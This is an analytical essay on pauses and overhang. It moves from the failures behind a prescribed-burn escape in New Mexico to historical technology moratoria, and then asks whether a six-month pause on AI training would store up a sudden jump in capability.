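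| Treatment | Davis and colleagues | Kelp and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Thinning, then a prescribed burn | 72% | not separated |
| Thinning, then burning the debris in piles | 62% | not separated |
| Fire, with or without thinning first | not pooled | 27% |
| Prescribed burn alone | 62% | not separated |
| Thinning alone | 27%, not significant | 8%, not significant |

Thinning leaves cut branches and treetops, which foresters call slash, on the ground, where they add fuel at the level where most fires travel. In 40% of the observations of thinning alone, the thinned forest burned more severely than the untreated forest beside it. Even where thinning removes the ladder fuels that carry fire up into the crowns, a hot enough fire on the ground can still scorch the crowns and kill trees through the bark. Thinning alone tended to reduce severity when the wildfire came within ten years, so it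 is usually better than no treatment. The larger benefit requires disposing of the slash, which nearly always means burning it.

Burning often depends on thinning, because some stands are so dense that crews cannot safely burn them until they have removed some trees. The burn-only sites that Davis and colleagues reviewed may have had less fuel before treatment, which would make burning alone look more effective than it would be in an overgrown forest. Fire is the only option in steep or remote country, where machines cannot go, and in wilderness areas, where the law forbids them. Thinning followed by burning was the only treatment that still reduced fire severity significantly after ten years.

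Kelp and colleagues found a reduction of 8.5% where homes meet wild land, which could have been chance, and 20% elsewhere. The choice of treatment may also explain the smaller reduction near homes. Most treatments there, where people most want protection, used the weaker mechanical methods, while most of those farther away used fire.

### Hermits Peak/Calf Canyon, 2022

The New Mexico burn, called Las Dispensas, was planned for forest above the city of Las Vegas. The forest is in the Gallinas watershed, which supplies drinking water to about 17,000 people. A severe fire in 2000 had burned only a small part of the watershed but sent ash into the city's water treatment works. The planned burn was meant to help prevent a worse fire.

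Foresters wrote the plan in 2019, and managers approved it again in October 2021, but its calculations of fire behavior did not include the grass and heavy slash that were on the ground by then. Thinning in 2008 had opened the canopy and let grass grow, and the summer rains of 2021 had added more. That July, contractors finished clearing the firelines. As their contract required, they dragged the slash at least 66 feet into the burn area and spread it up to two feet deep, in places beneath trees with low branches.

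The plan also underestimated the crew needed to contain an escape. It called for crews who could build a little over 1,500 feet of fireline an hour, enough to match the predicted speed of the fire. But firefighters have to contain a fire on both sides. When the U.S. Forest Service reviewers ran a standard calculation that allows for this, they found that crews would need to build almost 3,200 feet an hour, even under the most favorable assumptions.

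The crew had reasons to go ahead with the burn on 6 April 2022. A government shutdown, a court order protecting the Mexican spotted owl and the pandemic had delayed the district's burning for years, and staff felt pressure to catch up. Wind and damp fuel had prevented burning in March. Snow fell the weekend before, which managers saw as some relief from the long drought. However, the moisture in live conifer needles had fallen by an average of 19 percentage points since mid-March, and the prescription set no limit for it. The morning forecast put the day's lowest humidity between 9 and 13%, and the plan required at least 12%.

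At 11:34 the crew lit the test fire on a knob with little heavy fuel, because it would be easy to put out there. Some single trees caught fire where heavier fuel lay beneath them. An hour later the burn boss judged the test successful, and the crew continued downhill into the slash. The test had shown how fire behaved in the lightest fuel on the site. (A company that first gives an AI model to its most careful users might learn equally little about the others.)

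The first spot fire appeared at 1:35 and caused no trouble. Soon after two o'clock, an igniter made an extra, unannounced pass through the heavy slash. Trees caught fire, and embers started another fire outside the line, which the crew held to a quarter of an acre. The crew stopped lighting for a while but resumed at about 3:45. Several new spot fires appeared ten minutes later, and by 4:06 the burn boss counted about a dozen and asked for the contingency crews. They were at a training event in Taos, nearly two hours away, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Findings in fire report ‘incredibly disturbing’* (2022). Everyone on site withdrew at about 4:20, and the local manager declared a wildfire less than half an hour later.

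The lookout's handheld instrument overstated the humidity, which made conditions seem safer than they were. It showed 22% at one o'clock, but the reviewers recalculated the figure from the lookout's temperature readings and got 11%, already below the limit. At four o'clock the instrument showed 10%, and the recalculated figure was 6%. Nobody switched to half-hourly readings as humidity fell. The nearest automatic weather station was out of service, and the next one was on the far side of a high ridge.

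The reviewers concluded that the crew had followed its approved plan and that every part of the plan complied with policy. This is hard to reconcile with their own findings that the test site was unrepresentative, that the crew missed the extra weather readings, and that it kept lighting after clear signs of intense fire. The conclusion does hold for the paperwork, which was in order but described the forest incorrectly. New Mexico's governor objected to this mismatch in *Governor condemns missteps identified by Forest Service review of prescribed burn* (Office of the Governor of New Mexico, 2022), asking how managers could keep approving a plan several years old without allowing for the drought.

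A second burn in the same ranger district escaped more slowly. In January, crews burned piles of wood under varying amounts of snow, according to the Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center's *Gallinas Canyon Pile Prescribed Burn Declared Wildfire Review 2022* (2022). The fire smoldered underground through several snowstorms and resurfaced in April as the Calf Canyon Fire. Wildfire Today (2022) reports that it merged on 22 April with the Hermits Peak Fire, the Forest Service's name for the Las Dispensas escape. The 100 Fires Project (2023) describes an 11-mile run by the combined fires, with gusts of up to 67 miles per hour near Las Vegas and humidity at 6%.

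The merged fire burned more than 340,000 acres and destroyed at least 160 homes and over 900 other structures, according to *Fully Following Leading Practices for Agency Reforms Would Strengthen Prescribed Fire Program* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. It was the largest wildfire in the state's history. The Las Dispensas burn had been part of an effort to protect the water supply of Las Vegas, New Mexico. Floods from the burned slopes then killed at least three people and washed ash and debris into that supply, according to *Wildfire Wednesdays #141*.

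### The escape rate and the halt of 2022

Prescribed burns rarely escape. The U.S. Forest Service's *National Prescribed Fire Program Review* (2022) reports that 99.84% of burns go to plan, which leaves roughly seven escapes among the 4,500 or so burns each year. GAO lists fewer, with 43 escapes that managers declared wildfires between 2012 and 2021. The Independent reports 50,000 burn projects over that period, which makes the rate about one in 1,160, compared with one in 625 from the agency's own percentage. At either rate, a crew could work for a whole career without an escape.

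A rate like this counts a quarter-acre escape and Hermits Peak/Calf Canyon equally. The Forest Service deliberately burns 1.3 million acres in an average year, and that one fire covered about a quarter as much land. Damage from escapes, like wildfire damage in general, comes mostly from a few extreme cases, so a long run of successful burns is little help in predicting the size of the next escape. The number of escapes will probably rise, because the agency expected to need between 2.5 and 4 million acres of prescribed fire a year to meet its targets. If burns stayed the same size and escaped at the same rate, there would be between 13 and 22 escapes a year.

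Randy Moore, then chief of the Forest Service, halted all its prescribed burning on 20 May 2022 for a 90-day review. He expected the halt to do little harm because the agency does more than 90% of its burning between September and May, according to *Chief Moore Announces Prescribed Fire Pause and Review* (2022). The halt lasted nearly four months, according to Wildfire Today's *US Forest Service to resume prescribed fires* (2022), but most of it fell in the summer, so it postponed little work. A halt of the same length beginning in September could have prevented much of a year's burning, and fuel would have kept accumulating.

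The national reviewers examined escapes going back two decades and found causes that also appear in the New Mexico case. Staff had felt pressure to get work done, plans had described the fuel wrongly or ignored what grew next door, and contingency crews had been too far away. Moore let burning resume in September on seven conditions, several of which address what went wrong at Las Dispensas:

- Each forest had to check its burn plans against current conditions and have them approved again.
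- A manager could authorize lighting for only one day at a time. The Las Dispensas authorization had covered the whole of April.
- The burn boss had to confirm on site, in writing, that the authorization still fitted the conditions, and to consider whether the crew was tired, inexperienced or under pressure.
- The approving manager had to be present in the area for every high-complexity burn, and a manager for 30 to 40% of moderate ones.

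The remaining conditions standardized briefings, required supervisors to review the findings with everyone involved in burning, and put one person in charge of tracking progress nationally.

Land managers can also face pressure not to burn. Anthropocene Magazine quotes researchers who found that managers often have more to lose than to gain by lighting a fire. An escape can damage the career of whoever approved the burn, but nobody is blamed for not burning, even if the fuel left in place later burns in a wildfire. Stricter rules about personal sign-off may strengthen the incentive not to burn, though they also make careless burns less likely.

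GAO found that by June 2024 the Forest Service had made the seven immediate changes and started on others. The agency still had no plan for recruiting and keeping enough trained staff. After years of trying, it also had not settled on a way to measure whether its treatments were reducing risk in the places most exposed to wildfire.

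## Technologies that were paused and then resumed

When the Forest Service halted its burning in 2022, plants kept growing on their own. A technology needs people and money to improve, so a pause might leave it where it was. In December 2023, Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for technologies that had instead advanced rapidly after a pause. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* reports in its first line that there are none.

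### Heninger's search

Heninger drew on two collections of data. AI Impacts' Discontinuous Progress Investigation contains 21 case studies, most of which show the best performance to date on some measure over time. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which give a technology's average cost and the quantity produced over time. Together they provided several hundred graphs.

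He looked for technologies whose graphs showed steady growth, then a pause, then a fast climb back to the old trend. He counted a case only if something outside the technology, such as a war or a new law, had caused the pause, and inputs that improved in the meantime had caused the climb. He also considered products that governments had banned and later made fully legal again.

Land speed records came closest to returning to their earlier trend after a pause. The record rose through the 1920s and 1930s, then stopped in 1939 as the Second World War turned factories to other work. Nobody broke it again until 1947, and it rose little from then until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed the jet engine for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. A jet car first took the record in 1963, and the record rose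 extremely fast over the next two years. It then stalled again just short of the prewar trend.

Jet engines, the crucial input, did improve while the land speed record stood still, as the overhang argument requires. The timing fits less well, because the surge came 18 years after the war ended in 1945. Even if the real restraint was the military's hold on jet engines, which loosened around 1958, the surge came five years later. Setting land speed records is also a small pursuit, in which the most expensive cars have cost at most tens of millions of dollars. Heninger suspects that in a more important field, someone would have fitted a jet engine sooner and progress would have been smoother.

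The graph for fiber-optic cables looks even more like the pattern. Their performance, measured as data rate times distance, rose, flattened and then jumped back to its trend, but nobody had held the cables back. They improved in generations, most of which needed one major design change. The fourth needed three changes that worked only together, so it arrived late and brought a bigger gain. Particle accelerators slowed down in a similar way as each design neared its limits, and sped up when physicists invented another. Heninger excludes both because the delay was technical. In these cases the jump came from solving a hard problem, which ending a ban does not do.

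The bans Heninger examined offer weaker evidence. American factories improved a great deal during Prohibition (1920 to 1933), and other countries kept making alcohol, so producers might have come back with much lower costs. Heninger could not find comparable cost data from before and after. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden drop in price, but habits and taxes also affect drinking.

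Nuclear power is still restrained, so Heninger looked at what people expect to happen if the rules are loosened. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates now hope that looser rules would cut construction costs by a factor of ten, back to their 1960s level. If they believed in full catch-up, they would extend the old trend to the present and predict reactors a million times cheaper. Their not doing so is little evidence against a more modest catch-up, because that forecast would be absurd for anything made of concrete and steel, and the trend line rests on only four years of data. One reader of the survey thought that unused reactor designs were already a kind of overhang, but still expected slow growth at first if the rules changed, because the industry would have to rebuild its workforce and factories.

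Heninger found no good example of catch-up in several hundred graphs, but most of those technologies may never have had an outside pause. Calculating a base rate would require the number of outside pauses and the number that led to catch-up, and he reports neither. Many of his graphs also had no clear trend for progress to return to. Many did contain a pause, however, and growth afterwards was usually no faster than before, which is more informative. Earlier in 2023, AI Impacts had doubted that a great historical analogue exists, since it would need an input like training compute that grew over time until something outside the field stopped it. If such pauses are rare, the survey can make automatic catch-up look unlikely without being much evidence about the odds for AI.

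### Why catch-up might be rare

Heninger's first explanation is that bans tend to last. The people who won a temporary ban are still there when it is due to expire, and now have the advantage of defending the existing rules. The opposing industry has less money and influence than before. In 2011 Germany suspended part of its nuclear power program for three months after the Fukushima accident, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out.

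He also cites Zach Freitas-Groff's *Persistence in Policy* (2023), which followed policies that had narrowly won or lost in state referendums. About 40% of those that passed were still in force a century later. The other 60% or so had ended, most of them within the first few decades.

This explanation concerns whether a pause will end suddenly. It gives no reason to worry less about what happens if one does. It also suggests that a pause meant to last a year might last for twenty, which is a different problem.

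His second explanation is that a ban drives away money and talent. New technologies often depend on investors who expect large profits later, and even a temporary ban gives them a reason to invest elsewhere. Investors might return quickly once the ban ends, but skilled people would take longer, because students would have chosen other subjects and experienced staff would have changed careers. The point about money applies less to AI than to most young technologies, since AI companies already earn a lot from customers and would keep earning it during a training pause.

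The third explanation is that a pause reduces demand for the input, so the input improves more slowly. This effect matters most for chips, while a nuclear case better illustrates the other two explanations.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

On 22 August 1958 President Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons for a year from 31 October, while it negotiated a test ban. The Soviet Union carried out its last test before pausing on 3 November. No treaty bound either country, and at the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing after giving notice. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

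The American figures below come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) and leave out a few joint tests with Britain. The Soviet figures come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

| Year | American tests | Soviet tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |
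| 1963 | 43 | 0 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 |

The nuclear testing that followed the pause looks a lot like catch-up, at least on the Soviet side. From 1959 to 1962 the Soviet Union carried out 138 tests, slightly more than four times its 1958 total. The United States carried out 106, fewer than four times its 1957 total. The 1958 baseline is high because both countries seem to have hurried tests through before the pause began.

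During the pause, the United States dismantled most of what it needed for nuclear testing, while the Soviet Union appears to have prepared to resume. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985) covers the American side. William Ogle was a physicist who had helped run the tests, and colleagues finished the book after he died. According to its foreword, the Soviet Union set off 45 explosions in 65 days, including the largest bomb any nation has ever fired, with every sign of careful preparation. At Eniwetok, the American proving ground in the Pacific, the Army had 1,000 people at the end of 1958 and 20 a year later, when a contractor was looking after the site.

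The laboratories had also shifted away from testing. In mid-1959 Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, put the chance of ever resuming tests at about 50%, and planned to move roughly a tenth of his testing staff to other work within a year. Los Alamos asked for four deep shafts so that it could quickly resume testing underground. Officials had the shafts designed but postponed the drilling. Livermore, the other weapons laboratory, turned to methods of detecting secret tests and to Plowshare, a program to use nuclear explosions for peaceful projects such as digging a harbor in Alaska.

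Those projects kept together people and equipment that a test program needed, which is largely why the United States could test underground within two weeks of the first Soviet test. The book's epilogue attributes this to luck rather than planning. It adds that the country would have been worse off if the moratorium had ended a year or more earlier, before the laboratories had regrouped.

Tests in the atmosphere had no such substitute, and the Pacific series did not start until April 1962. Its high-altitude tests went badly. One rocket blew up 59 seconds after launch and dropped debris on the island below. A test called Bluegill failed three times before it worked on 26 October.

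Weapon design had continued during the pause. In 1959 Livermore proposed warheads that would kill mainly by radiation, later known as neutron bombs. Most of the designs that the United States tested over the Pacific in 1962 worked very well. These designs were a stock of untried methods, much like algorithmic overhang, that the United States could use once it had rebuilt the means to test them.

The epilogue warns against concluding that the laboratories could do without tests. Later underground explosions revealed faults in several weapons, and Robert Thorn, the deputy director of Los Alamos, told Congress in 1985 that the program had lost many people because of the moratorium. Ogle and his colleagues, who wrote the epilogue, had reason to stress such losses because they opposed a long test ban. But the proving ground was empty and the shafts had not been drilled, whatever their opinions.

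The pause also delayed some safety work. *Hydronuclear experiments*, a Los Alamos report, describes experiments during the moratorium that released almost no nuclear energy. They helped identify weapons that might produce a nuclear explosion if an accident set off their conventional explosive at a single point. Some of the design changes to these weapons had to wait until full testing resumed.

Heninger might fairly object that a count of tests measures how heavily a country used a technology, not how good the technology had become. The surge was also brief. From 1964 to 1970 the Soviet Union averaged about 16 tests a year, the same as in 1957. Still, a stock did build up during the restraint, lasted until the restraint ended and then came out suddenly. It is less clear that bunching the tests together did extra harm. Fallout, which frightened the public most, depends mainly on how much a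 country explodes in the open air, so 138 tests in sixteen months are not necessarily worse than the same number in four years.

The country that prepared for the end of the pause resumed at full speed, while the one that thought the pause might become permanent resumed late and clumsily. This difference matters for AI because a company that knows when a pause will end has a strong reason to keep its researchers and chips ready.

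### Recombinant DNA

In 1975, biologists replaced a pause on recombinant DNA experiments with safety rules. These experiments combine genetic material from different organisms, and the National Academy of Sciences had called for a temporary halt the year before because some of the experiments might create dangerous microbes. The Academy could not enforce the halt, but scientists complied. The rules that replaced it, set at the Asilomar Conference, prohibited certain experiments and required precautions for others. The National Institutes of Health made compliance a condition of its funding.

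*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* uses the case to show that ending a ban seldom restores the freedom researchers had before it. When the halt ended, researchers could not immediately run every experiment they had postponed, because new rules sorted the experiments by risk. Regulators have since relaxed some of those rules, but the field is still more tightly regulated than it was before 1974.

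The case provides little evidence about catch-up because the halt lasted less than a year and Heninger gives no measure of progress before and after it. It does show that a pause can end in an orderly way if the people who call it use the time to agree on what comes next. The test moratorium was also followed by an agreement, but only after the surge in testing. In August 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and American testing continued underground.

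### Warships and other proposed counterexamples

Readers of the survey offered several counterexamples. The best was the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which nearly stopped the construction of battleships and limited the size of the few that countries still built. Meanwhile, aircraft improved greatly, which made aircraft carriers far more useful. After the treaty system broke down in 1936 and war began, the United States built warships very quickly. One reader counted seven large American carriers at the start of the war and 27 new ones by 1945, besides many smaller escort carriers.

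Heninger looked at figures for the total tonnage of navies, which seemed to show overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. A naval historian then persuaded him that the figures were unreliable, because they mixed warships with supply ships and seemed in places to be wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger could not find a dataset for the period that was accurate even to within a factor of two.

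The size of a navy depends mostly on how threatened a country feels, so better data would not settle the matter. The United States would have built many carriers in a war with Japan with or without a treaty. The reader's case is stronger as an argument about surprise. Japanese planners faced several times as many carriers as they had seen before the war, and the reader believed that Japan would not have attacked if the Americans had built carriers steadily.

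Most of the other suggested cases do not involve a pause imposed from outside. Inventors took centuries to turn the principle of the steam engine into a practical machine because they lacked the necessary metallurgy and physics. AI researchers have often broken records soon after better chips arrived, which shows that hardware can improve before it is fully used. But no one had forced those researchers to pause. Expired patents were a more promising suggestion. A patent restrains everyone except its owner and ends completely on a date known in advance, which is unusually close to the kind of pause Heninger was looking for.

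The nuclear and naval cases are the only serious challenges to his answer, and both involved military rivals. In each, rivalry ended the restraint and gave governments a reason to spend heavily at once. An AI pause that ended because one country feared another would give them the same reason. How a pause ends therefore matters at least as much as how long it lasts, and we can learn little about how it will end from graphs of cable performance and accelerator energies.

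### Can chips keep improving without AI?

A reader of AI Impacts objected more generally that progress in many fields depends on research into the technology itself, which a pause stops. AI progress may depend more on computing power, which companies buy on a market and which could keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone trains a frontier model. If so, the means for faster progress could build up during an AI pause, unlike during pauses in most of the technologies in Heninger's graphs.

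Heninger replies with his third explanation, that AI is one of the largest markets for GPUs, the graphics chips most developers use, and the only market for TPUs, Google's AI chips. Without AI customers, chipmakers would have less money and less reason to improve their products. By contrast, record-breaking cars made up practically none of the demand for jet engines, so a halt to record attempts could not slow jet engine development.

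The strength of this reply depends on how much the pause would slow chip development. It is strong for the five-year ban on all AI progress that Heninger imagines, which would remove much of the reason to design better AI chips. It is weaker for a pause on training alone, because companies would still need chips to run their existing models for customers. A halt of a few months, such as the one proposed in 2023, would end before most chipmakers had changed their plans, but chips would not improve much in that time either. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, six months adds about 15%.

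Other inputs might also build up during a pause. The reader who proposed the naval treaty expected developers to spend it linking smaller models into larger systems, building simulators to test robots and designing more specialized chips, all of which would be ready for the first powerful model after the pause. That reader expected the first year afterwards to be unusually eventful, but did not expect AI to end up further ahead than it would have been without a pause. Most of this work could continue despite lower demand for the largest chips, and some of it would attract more people because large training runs were off limits.

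## The six-month training pause proposed in 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to spend the time writing shared safety rules with outside experts. It called on governments to impose the pause if companies would not stop. Thousands of AI scientists, business people and others signed the letter.

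No major company paused, but almost a year passed before anyone released a model that scored higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks in this index to give each model one score for general capability. GPT-4 scores 126.2. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released on 29 February 2024, was the first model to beat it, by 0.3 points, which is much less than the uncertainty in either score. A six-month pause beginning with the letter would have ended five months before that release. It could still have delayed later models, since companies were presumably preparing them during those six months.

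### Why opponents expected a jump

In September 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate about pausing AI. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, and many had signed the letter, but none argued for a plain six-month halt, which they saw as a compromise between proposals they liked better. Some expected companies to need more than six months to prepare their next large training runs anyway, so they thought a halt would change nothing. Others feared that China, or whichever companies cared least about safety and ignored the request, would gain six months on those that paused.

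The overhang objection went further, holding that a pause would do harm even if everyone complied. Chips and methods would keep improving during the pause, so AI would reach the same level of capability on the same date, but in one large step. Developers would lose the chance to find faults in the weaker models that would otherwise have come in between.

One opponent of any pause thought that nearly all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI came from jumps of this kind. Researchers can use an older, well-tested model to help check a new one that is only a little stronger, but after a big jump the old model may be too weak to help. The opponent also noted that most proposals, including the letter, did not cover hardware research, because chips have many other uses and are politically harder to restrict. If the computing power a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.5 years, it will be 16 times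 greater after a ten-year pause and 256 times greater after a twenty-year one. Lifting the pause in stages would only partly help, because developers would still get better hardware faster than they would have without a pause.

The letter, however, asked for six months, over which the same trend adds only 15%. Cheaper chips alone cannot justify the objection to so short a pause. The objection holds only if something else builds up during the pause, such as better methods, bigger budgets or chips that companies keep buying.

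Some participants preferred to save the pause until dangerous AI was close, and to make it no longer than the lead that careful developers had over everyone else. Safety researchers would then have more advanced models to study. But people might not recognize the right moment or know how large the lead is. Others wanted to pause until governments had set up an AI regulator like the one that approves new medicines. The regulator would determine how suddenly the pause ended, and could approve larger models a step at a time.

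### The replies

A reply from August 2023 argues that the direct effect of a pause is to delay any dangerous AI that would otherwise arrive during it. Overhang is a side effect, and anyone who thinks it outweighs the delay needs to show this for the particular case.

The reply also doubted that the stock would grow as fast as opponents expected, because a pause would reduce demand for chips and drive away money and talent. Heninger gave the same reasons later that year. As evidence, the reply cited the 2023 chip shortage, which suggested that manufacturers were expanding cautiously even in a boom. Critics answered that chip factories take a long time to build however keen manufacturers are, and that Nvidia would still have other customers, such as video gamers.

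The reply's best point is that an overhang does harm only to the extent that developers can use it faster than they would have made the same progress anyway. Suppose it would take two years of steady progress to get from today's models to very dangerous ones, and a one-year pause comes first. If developers can use the stored year of progress instantly after the pause, they jump halfway and cover the other half in a year. The dangerous models arrive on the original date, and safety researchers have lost a year of work with the models in between. But if developers still need two years after the pause, because each large training run takes months and builds on the previous one, researchers gain a year and lose nothing.

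### Catching up or resuming

AI Impacts left open how fully a company would catch up after a pause, but asked how much weaker than GPT-4 a model of the same size would have been if someone had trained it in 2018. If it would have been only slightly weaker, computing power was nearly all that mattered, and a company coming out of a pause could jump as far as its chips allowed. If it would have been much weaker, the company would also need methods and experience it had not gained during the pause.

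Some evidence suggests that the 2018 model would have been much weaker. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that much of the progress in training methods came from correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. Researchers published that correction in 2022, so a developer in 2018 would probably have wasted much of the computing power.

Scores on the index have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If a company stops for six months and then catches up completely, its score jumps by about 7 points and there is no lasting delay. If it only resumes at the old rate, there is no extra jump and the lasting delay is six months. If it makes up half the lost time, its score jumps by 3.5 points and it ends up three months late. The more a pause stores up for a later jump, the shorter the lasting delay.

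In the 2023 debate, people who opposed a pause by one country or company often said both that it would create an overhang and that it would give up the leader's advantage. These objections are in tension. If the leader can catch up quickly after the pause, it soon regains its lead, while otherwise it loses the lead but there is little overhang. If it catches up at a moderate pace, both problems remain to some degree.

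Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in cybersecurity the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) scores about as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. If only the makers of closed models had paused for six months that October while open-weight developers kept their pace, the gap would have nearly closed.

### What a one-year pause would store

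The computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI puts the growth since 2018 at 4.2 times a year and attributes it to faster chips, more chips and longer training runs. Better methods also let developers get the same result with less computing power.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Would it build up during a training pause? |
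|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.4x | Yes, as long as chipmakers keep investing |
| More chips in each run | 1.7x | Only if companies keep buying them |
| Longer training runs | 1.5x | No |
| Better methods | 2–6x | Partly |

Longer training runs cannot build up during a pause. A company could start a longer run the day after the pause ends, but it would have to wait longer for the run to finish. This source of growth may soon end anyway. Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027, and making them longer than that is probably not worthwhile.

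The growth in training compute can also be split into cheaper chips and higher spending. On the trend PauseAI cites, which ends in 2021, a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year. Spending on the largest runs must then grow about 3.8-fold a year to explain the rest of the fivefold annual growth. Total spending on computing has been rising at about that rate, by 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If every doubling counts equally, cheaper chips explain only about a sixth of the growth. Most of it depends on people continuing to spend more each year, which they can stop doing.

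Methods are the least certain part. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that estimates of progress in efficiency differ tenfold between sources. The gains have also been very uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of them, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The gains also depend on model size, and for very small models they may have been only 20-fold over a decade, less than the gain from better chips. Researchers who could train only small models during a pause might find it hard to tell which new methods would work well in large ones. In most years, a pause would probably store up modest refinements, but occasionally it might store up an enormous advance.

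These three cases estimate what a one-year pause might store up, taking threefold a year as a middling figure for how fast methods usually improve. In the third case, budgets halve, chips get cheaper at the usual rate, and methods improve at half their usual speed.

| During the year | Training compute | Methods | Combined | Index points stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input keeps growing | 5x | 3x | 15x | 14 |
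| Chips get cheaper, nothing else changes | 1.3x | 1x | 1.3x | 1.4 |
| Investment falls | 0.66x | 1.7x | 1.1x | 0.7 |

The last column assumes that a 15-fold increase has been producing 14 points a year, so each tenfold increase adds about 12 points. This conversion is rough, because the index rose by only 6 points a year before reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, although computing power was growing about as fast. At that earlier rate, the three cases would store 6, 0.6 and 0.3 points.

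The second case's estimate is too low if companies keep receiving chips they have already ordered. Epoch AI estimates that AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. If a company's own capacity grew that much during a pause, and it could use all of it in the next training run, it would store about 5 points even without new methods. A short pause that everyone expected to end on time would probably resemble this case or the first, because companies would have good reason to keep buying chips and doing research.

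In the third case there is hardly anything to release. Without the better methods, a company could afford a training run only two-thirds as large as it could have a year earlier. Whether investment would fall this far depends on how long people expected the pause to last. Epoch AI argues that investors prefer to expand computing in steps, seeing what each new generation of products earns before they pay for the next expansion. A training pause would remove the next generation of products and so delay that decision. But income from existing models might persuade investors to wait out the pause.

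These figures are much smaller than some used in the argument over the August 2023 reply. One critic calculated that a three-year pause would allow a training run 32,000 times larger. He or she assumed that three new generations of chips would each be four times better than the last, for a 64-fold gain, that better methods would contribute another 64-fold, and that budgets would grow eightfold. At the rate Epoch AI measured, chips become about 2.8 times faster in three years. Even if every input stayed on trend, the combined gain would be about 3,400-fold, roughly a tenth of the critic's figure. That is still a very large increase, so the objection is much stronger against long pauses, provided that investment continues.

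Using what has built up also takes time. Epoch AI estimates that a company can rent a modest number of chips almost immediately, but that buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A new data center takes one to two years, and a new chip factory four to five. Companies that had kept building through a pause could start a large training run immediately, while those that had stopped would face these delays. The delays can be shorter, since xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days.

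### Seven points on the index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the index. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%. The method therefore gives every model a capability, *C*, and every benchmark a difficulty, *D*, on the same scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100% and α sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The paper fits *C*, *D* and α to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that were tested on different benchmarks can be compared through other models that were tested on both benchmarks.

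The index uses the same method with different units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, so 7 points is about a third of the difference between them. Ho and colleagues also related capability to the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. By that relationship, a gain of 7 points roughly triples the task length.

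At the recent rate, a six-month pause would store at most seven points, because that figure assumes developers fully catch up afterward. Some progress would also happen during the pause. For example, developers can often improve a finished model's results by letting it compute for longer before it answers.

Jumps of nearly this size have happened without a pause. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had held the previous record of 169. A full six-month overhang would have made the jump 7 points instead of 5. The record rose even more on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI's first reasoning models took it from 130.0 to 136.6. By that December it had reached 142.7, a rise of nearly 13 points in six months. That jump came from a new way of training and using models, which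 no restraint had held back.

In 2023 the index was rising by about 6 points a year, so a six-month pause would have stored up about 3 points at most. It would probably not have produced a jump of unprecedented size, which is somewhat reassuring about the 2023 proposal in particular.

The comparison needs care, though, because the jump in capability after a pause could be larger than the pause alone would store up, since the first large training run might take months more to finish. An industry-wide pause would also end for everyone at once, and several companies might release much stronger models within weeks of one another. Fable 5.2, by contrast, was one company's model, although OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon joined it at the top of the index.

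Points on the index also don't measure danger. A small gain could add a lot of danger if it took models past the level needed for a particular kind of attack, while a large gain that came mostly from mathematics might add little. The index is based on the assumption that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is not really true. In their data, Anthropic's models did better on coding than the single number predicted and worse on a test involving images. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard expected of an employee.

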